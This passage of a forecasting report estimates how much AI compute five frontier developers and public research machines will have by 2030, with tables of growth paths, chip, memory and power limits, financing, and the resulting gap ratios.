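Most of the delays are between six months and a year and a half, with Aurora as the outlier. Lux was meant to avoid the usual wait. The Department of Energy (2025) promised to build it "at record speeds" by sharing the work and cost with AMD. It took about a year to go from announcement to the TOP500 list, which is fast for a government machine but more than six months behind the plan.

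A delay now reduces a public machine's size relative to private frontier compute more than it used to. The five frontier developers' compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025. A public machine planned for the start of that year but delivered at the end would have been less than a quarter as large, relative to theirs, as its planners intended (own calculation).

Governments also reverse their decisions. In 2023, Britain promised £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh. A new government shelved it in August 2024, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, then revived both projects in 2025. These reversals, not technical problems, delayed the Edinburgh machine by almost a year.

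India was able to get almost four times as many chips as it had aimed for because it rented them in companies' data centres and did not have to design and build its own. But researchers can use the chips only as long as the subsidy lasts and the owners want to rent them out.

### What higher prices do to public orders

South Korea is the clearest case of prices delaying a public machine. KISTI, which owns Hangang, repeatedly failed to find a supplier in 2023 and 2024 because demand for AI had pushed up GPU prices and its budget no longer covered the machine it wanted. The government raised the budget by about half, from about ₩293 billion to ₩448 billion, and KISTI signed a contract in 2025. Hangang joined the TOP500 in November 2026.

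The evidence that prices delayed the American machines is weaker. Neither Oak Ridge nor Argonne blames prices when describing Lux and Equinox, and construction, power supply or contract talks could explain the delays just as well. The record-low turnover on the TOP500 doesn't show whether prices were the cause either.

Higher prices would certainly affect future orders. A government with $100 million a year to rent compute could get about 5,900 H100e at $1.95 an hour each, but only 2,500 at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026 (own calculations). A company can respond by borrowing more or charging its customers more, while a science agency usually has to wait for the next budget. Canada's plan is a fixed sum of money, so it would buy fewer chips if prices rose. The British and Japanese targets are in exaflop/s, so those governments would have to spend more or miss their targets.

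Plans that promise a number of chips, such as the gigafactories and Korea's purchases, could deliver more compute than they appear to. If the next generation improved on Blackwell by as much as Blackwell improved on the H100, 100,000 new chips would be worth 640,000 H100e, compared with 253,000 for the same number of Blackwell chips (own illustration). A delay might therefore increase the compute these projects eventually get, if the buyers can afford the newer chips.

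### The planned total for 2030

The final table adds up the plans under two sets of assumptions. "Delivered in full" means that every machine arrives by the end of 2030 and that all of today's public machines are still running. In the other case:

- Half of the compute in today's open machines retires.
- The UK, the EU's AI factories, South Korea's purchases and Canada deliver half of what they planned.
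- FugakuNEXT slips into 2031.
- Solstice fails to find investors.
- Two of the five gigafactories open.

Both cases include Lux, Horizon and Hangang because they already exist. They also include Equinox and Discovery because those systems could be two years late and still arrive in time.

Even if governments build everything they have promised, the open machines of 2030 would have about an eighth of the compute that the five frontier developers used at the end of 2025. That would be five times the public compute of 2025, whereas public clusters in Epoch AI's data grew 1.8 times a year, a rate that would make them 19 times as large after five years (own calculations). Part of the difference arises because governments can order a machine in 2028 and have it running by 2030, too late for a list made in 2026. The figures include only existing promises, so a forecast should allow for some new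 ones.

All figures are in H100e and are this report's own calculations.

| Tier | Delivered in full | Delivered late or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, machines from before 2026 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| Tier 1, new in the United States | 197,000 | 70,000 |
| Tier 1, new in the UK and EU | 146,000 | 73,000 |
| Tier 1, new in Japan, South Korea and Canada | 253,000 | 55,000 |
| **Tier 1 total, open to academics** | **746,000** | **273,000** |
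| Tier 2, restricted government machines, without Mission and Vision | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Tier 3, only the company-run projects described above | 1.5 million | 580,000 |

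## How much compute could the leading AI companies have by 2030?

The five frontier developers will probably have around 200 million H100e at the end of 2030, about 32 times the 6.1 million they used at the end of 2025. This forecast assumes that their compute doubles every year, a marked slowdown from 2025, when it grew 4.2-fold. To keep up the 2025 rate until 2030, they would need more chips than the world is likely to make and more electricity than the United States can generate.

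The table extends four constant growth rates from the same starting point (own calculations).

| Growth per year | H100e at the end of 2030 | Power | Cost to build at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 47 million | 12 GW | $0.5 trillion |
| 2 times | 196 million | 50 GW | $1.9 trillion |
| 2.5 times | 600 million | 150 GW | $5.7 trillion |
| 4 times | 6.3 billion | 1,600 GW | $61 trillion |

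The power column starts from OpenAI's fleet. Its 1.9 GW ran about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts for each. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers did 1.34 times as much work per watt each year between 2019 and 2025. Five more years at that rate would give:

1.1 ÷ 1.34^5 ≈ 0.255 kilowatts per H100e

Nvidia's move from the H100 to the GB200 cut the power per H100e by about 43%, which is close to this trend assuming two years between the chips (own calculation). A real fleet also contains older chips, so it would need somewhat more power than the table shows. The difference is largest on the slowest path, where old chips make up more of the total.

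The cost column is the power in gigawatts multiplied by $38 billion, the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The starting figure of 6.1 million H100e could be wrong by about a fifth, but that matters little because the differences between the paths' endpoints are much larger.

### Why fourfold growth can't last

The fourfold path ends at 1,600 GW. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, put the total capacity of all American power plants at 1,280 GW. The fourfold path would cost $61 trillion, about half of what the world economy produces in a year.

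Fourfold annual growth in compute would end well before 2030. Even with more efficient chips, the five companies' power use would roughly triple every year, to about 20 GW at the end of 2026, 60 GW at the end of 2027 and 180 GW at the end of 2028 (own calculations). Dean expected all the AI in the world to need about 62 GW in 2027. According to The Information, the consultancy McKinsey projects that data centre demand could reach 156 GW in 2030. Fourfold growth is therefore possible for another year or so, but by the end of 2028 the five companies alone would exceed McKinsey's 2030 figure for the whole industry.

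### Outgrowing the rest of the industry

The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, but they can't do so for long, as Josh You of Epoch AI explained in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can quadruple their compute in a year while the world's stock triples only by taking a larger share of it. At those rates, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

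To keep quadrupling after that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

All five companies together have less room to grow. They used 38% to 51% of working compute at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to install. At the growth rates in You's example, they would be using all of it sometime between spring 2028 and spring 2029 (own calculation). In practice they would have to stop earlier, because other customers hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and Google and Meta need chips to select posts and advertisements.

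Supply has also grown a little more slowly than the threefold annual growth in You's example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, the five companies would use up the available supply between mid-2027 and spring 2028 (own calculation).

Longer-run growth rates for the world's supply look higher because they include the boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Total capacity can grow faster than sales for a while, but the two rates gradually converge. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the world would have about 2.2 billion H100e at the end of 2030 (own calculation). The five companies' compute could then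 grow 2.5 times a year without increasing their share, but growing fourfold each year would require almost three times as many chips as the whole world would have.

Sales may well slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs of this but can't yet tell them apart from chance, or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026.

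One objection to You's argument is that the leading companies' demand will itself increase production. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold. This shortage raises prices and gives chipmakers a reason to expand. Whether they can do so by 2030 depends on which parts of the chip are scarce.

### Chips and memory

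An AI chip consists of a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. A process called advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. A year later it could package 65,000 to 75,000, about 1.9 times as many. Dean assumes that chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful each year. Together, these rates would multiply the total computing power of the chips TSMC can package by about 2.5 a year (own calculation), the same as the growth that Epoch AI measures in chip sales.

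Logic wafers are likely to become scarce later. If the number needed for AI chips also grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, it would reach all of 2025's advanced production in early 2029 (own calculation), and makers of phones and computers want those wafers too. Dean expected this limit to slow growth in the number of AI chips from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25 after 2027. With better chips, the compute sold each year would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year (own calculation).

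More factories would raise the limit, but they take years to plan and build. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years and a new cutting-edge plant takes four to five. A company that wants a new plant to produce chips in 2030 therefore has to commit to it about now.

Memory is already in short supply. Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, and that its price jumped in early 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. Manufacturers can move production from ordinary memory to HBM, but this is making phones and computers more expensive. The market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive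 in 2027* (2026).

IDC also says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all available memory capacity. If so, AI companies could at most double their share, even by taking all the memory that now goes to phones and other products. Any growth beyond that has to come from new memory factories or chips that need less memory for the same work. Memory supply is probably the tightest physical limit for the next two years.

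### Electricity and places to build

The doubling path would need about 50 GW for the five companies. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued, about 36 GW of the power would be used in the United States, or less than 3% of the country's generating capacity (own calculation). On the 2.5-times path, the share would be about 8%. Data centres also need power for cooling, which would raise both percentages.

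The United States can find 3% of its power capacity over five years, but delivering it to particular places on time is harder. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest in operation in November 2026. It has 1,037 MW of computing equipment. The doubling path would require about 48 campuses of that size, and the 2.5-times path about 145 (own calculations).

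Each of these campuses needs land, permits and a connection to the grid. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Companies can save time by starting on several sites at once. Anthropic is doing this, and will use five new data centres from different developers, each with 168 to 430 MW. Smaller sites are easier to supply with power, and if one is delayed, the others can still open.

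Local opposition could slow many sites at once if it becomes a national political issue. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 American midterm elections would delay data centre construction. But investors' worries are weak evidence of future permit decisions. Opposition seems more likely to delay projects and push them elsewhere than to stop the build-out.

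### Contracts and debt

Companies have signed contracts for much of their growth to 2027. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by December, its power capacity would have grown more than sixfold in two years. Anthropic expects over 3.5 GW at the end of 2026 and, according to 金融界, aims to double that in 2027. It has also agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. With better chips, these plans would give OpenAI about 20 million H100e and Anthropic about 11 million at the end of 2027. Each company's compute would have grown at least threefold a year (own calculations).

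How fast Anthropic's spending grows depends on when its $900.9 billion in total commitments falls due. Spread evenly from 2027 to 2045, the commitments would come to about $47 billion a year, not much more than the annual rate of $40 billion that Anthropic was already spending in the third quarter of 2026 (own calculation). But computing leases are usually much shorter than 19 years, so a large part of the money is probably due in the next few years.

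Sources disagree about whether companies can pay for these plans. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence is that Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure it had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year.

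The largest part is $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses, up to a limit, on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accept 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but want 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't guarantee and which the new company would repay last. Another $15.2 billion pays for the five new data centres, with Google supporting the rent.

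So lenders will finance a young company if an established supplier shares the risk. It is less clear how much risk suppliers can take on. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would require about $690 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees (own calculation). Suppliers would have to be very confident in their customers to guarantee that much.

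### The big technology companies' budgets

Anthropic and OpenAI rent compute, so they also depend on what the big technology companies can afford to build. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already done so, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

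The companies remain profitable, but they have less cash to spare. Amazon's cash flow after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling new shares.

Selling shares has since become less attractive. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Xinhua reported another fall in American technology shares on 4 December. Lower share prices would mainly affect the data centres of 2028 and later, which still need funding, because they don't cancel orders already placed.

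Financial analysts expected spending to level off even without a crash. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the big technology companies' capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

Level spending still buys more compute each year, because AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective annually. A rough model of the world's supply can combine the two:

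1. The world bought about 13.3 million H100e in 2025, since its stock tripled to 20 million.
2. Sales in later years rise in proportion to the spending in Vanguard's chart, and by a further 30% a year as chips improve.
3. The stock at the end of 2030 is everything sold until then, with no allowance for retired chips.

The world's supply of AI chips is projected to reach 440 million H100e by the end of 2030. It grows 2.6 times in 2026, in line with recent measurements, but only about 1.5 times in 2030. If the five companies' compute grew 2.5 times a year, they would have 600 million H100e, more than the whole world's supply. Doubling every year would give them 45% of the supply, compared with 31% of all chips sold by the end of 2025 (own calculations).

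The consensus could be too low, but if spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030 (own calculation), or around 6% of the world's present economic output.

### Legal limits and pauses

All four growth paths assume that governments let companies keep building. Two proposals in the U.S. Congress, neither of which is law, could restrict AI development. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development.

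A law's effect on compute would depend on what it restricted. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A pause like that leaves the chips in place, and a company can use many of them to serve customers. A long ban on training would probably reduce investment, but only gradually, because companies would still have contracts to honour.

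If a law stopped all installation of new chips or data centres for a year, the doubling path would end at 98 million H100e instead of 196 million. A permanent freeze from the end of 2027 would hold the five companies at roughly 25 to 45 million, depending on how fast they had grown by then (own calculations). Past trends can't show how likely such a law is, so the forecast is best read as assuming there won't be one.

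### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts made in 2025 for private compute have so far been accurate or too low. Pilz and colleagues extended past trends to June 2030 and projected a single AI supercomputer with 2 million chips, the computing performance of 20 million H100s, hardware worth $200 billion and a power demand of 9 GW. They thought so much power would be hard to get at one site, and that companies would probably spread training runs over several.

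The largest sites are ahead of that projection. The projected figure for June 2026 was 500,000 H100e, but Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by the middle of that year (own calculation). The projected figure for June 2027 was 1 GW, which New Carlisle passed by November 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, compared with about 2.4 times in the projection (own calculations).

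According to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no site is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which growth should return to the trend. To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the largest site's power would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year from New Carlisle's level (own calculation). That is slightly slower than the yearly doubling from 2019 to 2025, so the projection is still plausible, though nobody has yet run a site of even 2 GW.

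Dean's forecast for the whole world was close, but he underestimated the leading company's growth.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues: largest site, June 2026 | 500,000 H100e | About 1.1 million |
| Pilz and colleagues: largest site, June 2027 | 1 GW | 1,037 MW by November 2026 |
| Dean: world stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| Dean: leading company's compute | 3.4 times a year | OpenAI grew 4.5 times in 2025 |
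| Epoch AI: big technology companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
| Wall Street, January 2026: AI capital spending in 2026 | $485 billion | Raised to $730 billion by July |

The last two rows cover the same companies. Epoch AI extended the existing trend and was almost exactly right, while Wall Street analysts expected a slowdown and had to raise their forecast by half, according to The Next Web. That is a reason to doubt the flat spending in Vanguard's chart.

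In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer, with each tenfold increase in a company's compute adding about a year between planning and use. On that forecast, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year at the time, and has since sped up to a factor of about three. The slowdown could still come, because the longest delays in Epoch AI's argument come from building power plants and chip factories, and companies are only now reaching the scale at which they need many new ones.

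### The likeliest path

The five companies' compute will probably grow about threefold in 2026, then more slowly each year. The table compares one such path, with yearly growth factors of 3, 2.5, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5, with the world supply implied by the analysts' spending forecasts (own calculations, in millions of H100e).

| End of year | World, all chips sold | Five frontier developers | Their share |
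|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 6.1 | 31% |
| 2026 | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| 2027 | 112 | 46 | 41% |
| 2028 | 196 | 83 | 42% |
| 2029 | 297 | 132 | 45% |
| 2030 | 440 | 199 | 45% |

The first two factors are based on the companies' contracts, with some allowance for delays at OpenAI and slower growth at SpaceXAI, which rents out many of its chips. The later factors reflect flat spending, scarcer logic wafers and less compute left to take from others. This path reaches almost the same total by 2030 as steady doubling, but it is nearly twice as high at the end of 2027, with 46 million H100e compared with 25 million.

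The leading AI companies could reasonably have about 135 to 285 million H100e by the end of 2030. The low end assumes that their share of the world's chips stays at 31%. The high end assumes that their share reaches 45% and that spending from 2027 onwards is 50% higher than analysts expect, an underestimate like the one they made for 2026. Even with that extra spending, the companies would need 95% of the world's chips for their compute to grow 2.5 times a year (own calculations). Compute would probably grow that fast only if AI raised economic growth enough to pay for far more chip factories, and soon enough for them to produce chips by 2030.

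The 1.5-times path is also unlikely. It ends at 47 million H100e, about what the companies would have at the end of 2027 if they carried out most of their current plans. Growth would then have to nearly stop, most plausibly because of a legal freeze or a financial crash that left data centres half built.

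## How wide will the gap be in 2030?

At the end of 2030, the five frontier developers will probably have about 280 times as much compute as the public machines open to academics, up from about 41 times at the end of 2025. The ratio has roughly an 80% chance of falling between 100 and 800 (own estimates, explained below). Most of the uncertainty that governments can't control comes from how fast the companies grow.

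### Extending past trends

If both sides grow at steady rates, one formula gives the gap ratio after *t* years:

G(t) = G(0) × (private growth ÷ public growth)^t

G(0) is the starting ratio. The growth terms are yearly factors, so 2 means doubling. If public and private compute both triple in a year, the ratio stays the same, even if the companies add many more chips.

The simplest forecast uses the dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI maintains, in which companies held 80% of the computing power in 2025. Treating the rest as public gives a starting ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. With the dataset's growth rates of 2.7 for private compute and 1.8 for public, the ratio in 2030 is:

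4 × (2.7 ÷ 1.8)^5 = 4 × 1.5^5 ≈ 30

The public share would then be 1 ÷ (1 + 30), or about 3%.

This is only a first estimate, partly because the growth rates are uncertain. For the leading machines, Pilz and colleagues give 90% intervals of 2.5 to 2.9 for private growth and 1.6 to 2.2 for public growth. Combining the slowest private rate with the fastest public rate gives a ratio of about 8 in 2030, and combining the fastest private rate with the slowest public rate gives 78 (own calculations).

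The starting ratio of 4 is a bigger problem, because the dataset misses most private compute and includes smaller companies as well as frontier developers. Dividing the five developers' 6.13 million H100e by the 150,000 H100e in open public machines gives a ratio of 41. At the same growth rates, that ratio would reach about 310 in 2030 (own calculation).

That figure is close to the central estimate of 280, but only because two errors cancel out. It assumes that private compute will grow 2.7-fold a year, when the average will probably be about twofold. It also overstates the growth of public compute, which would be only about 1.4-fold a year even if governments kept all their present promises (own calculation).

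### Why private growth matters most

The table keeps public growth at 1.8 and varies private growth (own calculations).

| Private growth per year | Gap multiplied by, in five years | Ratio in 2030, starting from 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 16 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 69 |
| 2.5 times | 5.2 | 211 |
| 4 times | 54 | 2,200 |

The gap narrows only in the top row. The growth rate assumed in all four rows is also optimistic about public compute, since growth of 1.8x a year would bring it to 2.8 million H100e by 2030, nearly four times what governments have promised.

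No single public plan affects the gap as much as the differences between these rows. If Japan cancelled FugakuNEXT but every other public plan went ahead, the gap would be only about 26% wider. It would widen by the same amount if the companies' compute grew 2.09-fold a year instead of twofold (own calculations).

Delays to private projects can also involve far more compute than public plans do. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 5.8 GW of American data centre capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028 to open late, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). At the efficiency likely by then, that capacity would power about 11 million H100e, or 14 times the compute of all the open public machines promised for 2030 (own calculation).

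University purchases are smaller still. Harvard is considering spending $25 million on a cluster of roughly 1,100 GPUs, which could double its AI computing capacity (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity*, 2026). If Harvard chose Blackwell chips, it would gain about 2,800 H100e. The five developers probably added that much every two hours in 2026 (own calculation).

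### Public plans against private growth

Combining the private growth paths with the public plans requires three cases for what governments deliver by the end of 2030:

- **In full.** Every planned machine is running, and so are all of today's.
- **Late.** Governments cancel nothing, but Solstice, FugakuNEXT, the Canadian machines and half of the British expansion slip into 2031.
- **Late and in part.** This is the lower of the two totals for public plans given earlier, with 273,000 H100e in open machines.

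The main table includes all government research machines, even restricted ones such as El Capitan. The five companies had about 30 times as much compute as these machines at the end of 2025. The column headings give the companies' yearly growth and their compute in 2030 (own calculations).

| Public plans | Public H100e | 1.5 times (47 million) | 2 times (196 million) | 2.5 times (600 million) | 4 times (6.3 billion) |
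|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 797,000 | 58 | 250 | 750 | 7,900 |
| Late | 438,000 | 110 | 450 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Late and in part | 324,000 | 140 | 610 | 1,800 | 19,000 |

The gap widens in every cell of the table. It nearly doubles even if governments deliver everything they have planned and the companies' compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. Under present plans, the gap would stay at 30-fold only if the companies' compute grew by no more than about 1.3-fold a year (own calculation).

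The gap is about 2.5 times as wide in the bottom row as in the top one, and three times as wide in the 2.5-fold column as in the twofold column. Delivering the plans on time would still help researchers a lot, giving them more than twice as much compute, but it can't offset a small increase in the companies' growth rate.

The next table leaves out the restricted machines. Its lower half also leaves out inference, assuming the companies use half their compute for research and development. It omits the fourfold path, which is not physically feasible.

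| What the table compares | Public plans | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company compute with open machines | In full | 62 | 260 | 800 |
| | Late | 120 | 510 | 1,500 |
| | Late and in part | 170 | 720 | 2,200 |
| Company research compute with open machines | In full | 31 | 130 | 400 |
| | Late | 60 | 250 | 770 |
| | Late and in part | 85 | 360 | 1,100 |

At the end of 2025, the ratios were about 41 for all company compute and 20 for research compute (own calculations).

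The assumption that half of private compute goes to research may be too high for 2030. Epoch AI found that the share of OpenAI's compute used for research and development fell from 2024 to 2025. If user growth pushed the research share down to 30%, the ratios in the lower half of the table would fall by 40%. But AI projects may get only about a third of the time on public machines, and counting only that third would triple every ratio in the table.

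The gap could look far smaller if company-owned sovereign AI projects were counted as public. The largest planned cluster on Epoch AI's list is a campus in Abu Dhabi with mixed public and private ownership. Epoch AI very roughly estimates it at 20 million H100e in 2030, based on a planned 5 GW of power. Counting the campus as public would cut the ratio on the twofold path from 260 to about 10 (own calculation). But American companies will operate it with the Emirati company G42, and OpenAI is due to use part of it, so those chips would belong on the private side.

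### The likeliest gap

The central estimate takes the likeliest private path from the previous section, which ends at 199 million H100e.

Forecasts for AI spending fell sharply in November 2026, which could be a reason to lower that figure. SemiAnalysis now expects the world to spend $923 billion on AI chips in 2030, 40% less than in its previous forecast, which was only 11 days old (456X Semi-AI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). EconoTimes attributes the cut mainly to slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing.

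The forecast number of chips falls much less than forecast spending. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for shipments from 2026 to 2030 by 17%, according to TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元*. Most of the drop in spending is due to cheaper chips, 456X Semi-AI reports.

Even after the November cut, SemiAnalysis's spending forecast implies more compute than the private path includes. Blackwell chips cost about $15,000 per H100e in 2025. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, the forecast spending for 2027 to 2030 would bring the world's total to roughly 600 million H100e. The previous section's estimate was 440 million, based on more cautious spending forecasts. With 45% of the higher total, the five companies would have about 275 million (own calculations), so the November revision is not a good reason to expect fewer than 199 million.

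Electricity forecasts make a much higher figure unlikely. *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the property company JLL expects global data-centre capacity to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030. If the five companies grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need about 150 GW, or three quarters of that total. If they doubled each year, they would need about 50 GW. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes an International Energy Agency report that projects the same capacity for 93 large AI sites. The five companies won't get all of those sites, but they can also use smaller ones.

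Present plans will probably provide about 330,000 H100e of public compute by the end of 2030, midway between the late case and the late-and-in-part case. Governments will also order machines they haven't announced yet. If they spend $5.5 billion on these over three years, at about $15,000 per H100e including buildings, they will add about 370,000 H100e. That makes 700,000 in total (own estimates).

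The table shows the path from 2025 to 2030 (own estimates).

| End of year | Five frontier developers, H100e | Open public machines, H100e | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6.1 million | 150,000 | 41 |
| 2026 | 18 million | 190,000 | about 100 |
| 2027 | 46 million | 260,000 | about 170 |
| 2028 | 83 million | 370,000 | about 230 |
| 2029 | 132 million | 510,000 | about 260 |
| 2030 | 199 million | 700,000 | about 280 |

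The gap has probably more than doubled in 2026. The companies' compute roughly tripled, while the public side gained Horizon, Hangang, half of Lux and a few other machines. After 2028 the gap widens slowly because private growth slows and more planned public machines open. The public share of combined compute falls from 2.4% in 2025 to about 0.35% in 2030 (own calculation).

The 80% range of 100 to 800 comes from separate ranges for each side. The companies will probably have between 100 million and 300 million H100e, and open public machines will probably have between 300,000 and 1.8 million. The public range is wider, at a factor of six compared with three, because a few political decisions could greatly change the public total. For example, the EU could open part of its gigafactories to researchers. China could also turn out to have large public machines.

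Chip prices affect both sides, which makes very high and very low ratios somewhat more likely than these ranges suggest. A financial crash would cut companies' orders and make chips cheaper for governments, while a long boom would do the opposite.

### The cost of keeping up

To keep the ratio at 41, governments would need about 4.9 million H100e in open machines at the end of 2030, seven times the central estimate. They would need 20 million to have a tenth as much compute as the five companies.

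The cost depends on when governments buy. One H100e would cost about $23,000 in 2027 and $9,700 in 2030, with the same building costs and efficiency gains as for the private growth paths. The table assumes that governments catch up to each target in 2027 and then keep pace with the companies (own calculations).

| Target | Public H100e at the end of 2030 | Average cost per year, 2027 to 2030 | Power added |
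|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 2025 ratio of 41 | 4.9 million | $17 billion | 1.8 GW |
| Hold a tenth of private compute | 20 million | $74 billion | 7.7 GW |

These costs cover construction and chips but not staff or electricity. Governments could save money by waiting and buying everything in 2030, when the first target would cost about $47 billion in total and the second about $190 billion. But researchers would have to do without the extra compute until then.

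Another estimate for the second target is higher, at about $290 billion. The leading machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would have about as much compute as that target. Its hardware would cost $200 billion, and its buildings and power equipment would cost about $90 billion more.

Current public budgets are much smaller. Governments outside China probably spend around $3 billion a year on AI machines open to researchers, about a third of it through EuroHPC. Even the task force that designed NAIRR proposed only $2.6 billion over six years. Keeping the ratio at 41 would take nearly six times current spending, and raising public compute to a tenth of private compute would take about 25 times current spending (own estimates).

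Governments could afford the first target if they shared the cost, since $17 billion a year is only a third of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. That would still be a very unusual amount for public science. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues found, cost about $600 million each, so $17 billion would buy about 28 such machines every year.

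Existing public plans already rely on prices falling quickly. The first stage of Britain's AI Research Resource, made up of Isambard-AI and a smaller Cambridge machine called Dawn, had £250 million in funding, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). That is about £45,000 per H100e. If the planned expansion costs £1 billion, it comes to about £10,000 per H100e, so each pound would have to buy over four times as much compute. If compute per pound improved by 30% a year, it would be 3.7 times as high after five years, which is nearly enough (own calculations).

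### Figures to watch

A few figures, updated every year, would show whether the gap is heading for the top or the bottom of the range. The middle column gives the values that fit the central estimate. These are this report's own calculations, except for capital spending and the largest site.

| Figure | On the central path | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the five developers | 46 million H100e at the end of 2027, 83 million at the end of 2028 | Growth still above twofold in 2028, or below 1.5-fold in 2027 |
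| AI chips sold worldwide, in H100e | 1.9 times as many in 2027 as in 2026 | Growth that stays at 2.5-fold |
| Big technology companies' capital spending | About $1.1 trillion in 2027 | A fall, or another rise of 50% or more |
| Largest single AI site | Little growth until mid-2027, then doubling every seven months | No new record by mid-2028 |
| Open public machines | 260,000 H100e at the end of 2027 | A contract for Solstice, or a delay to FugakuNEXT |
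| Researchers' share of shared machines | Half of Solstice, none of the gigafactories | Written guarantees of time for researchers |
| Companies' research share of compute | About half | A fall to 30% or less |

The companies' totals for 2026 and 2027 won't be much help in predicting whether growth will slow or hold steady. On the central path, the totals grow very fast at first and reach 46 million H100e at the end of 2027, compared with 38 million under steady 2.5-fold growth. The two paths separate in 2028, when growth on the central path slows to 1.8-fold.

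Chip sales could give an earlier signal. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* tracks these sales quarterly. For the central path to hold, sales growth has to slow during 2027 from its rate of 2.5-fold a year.

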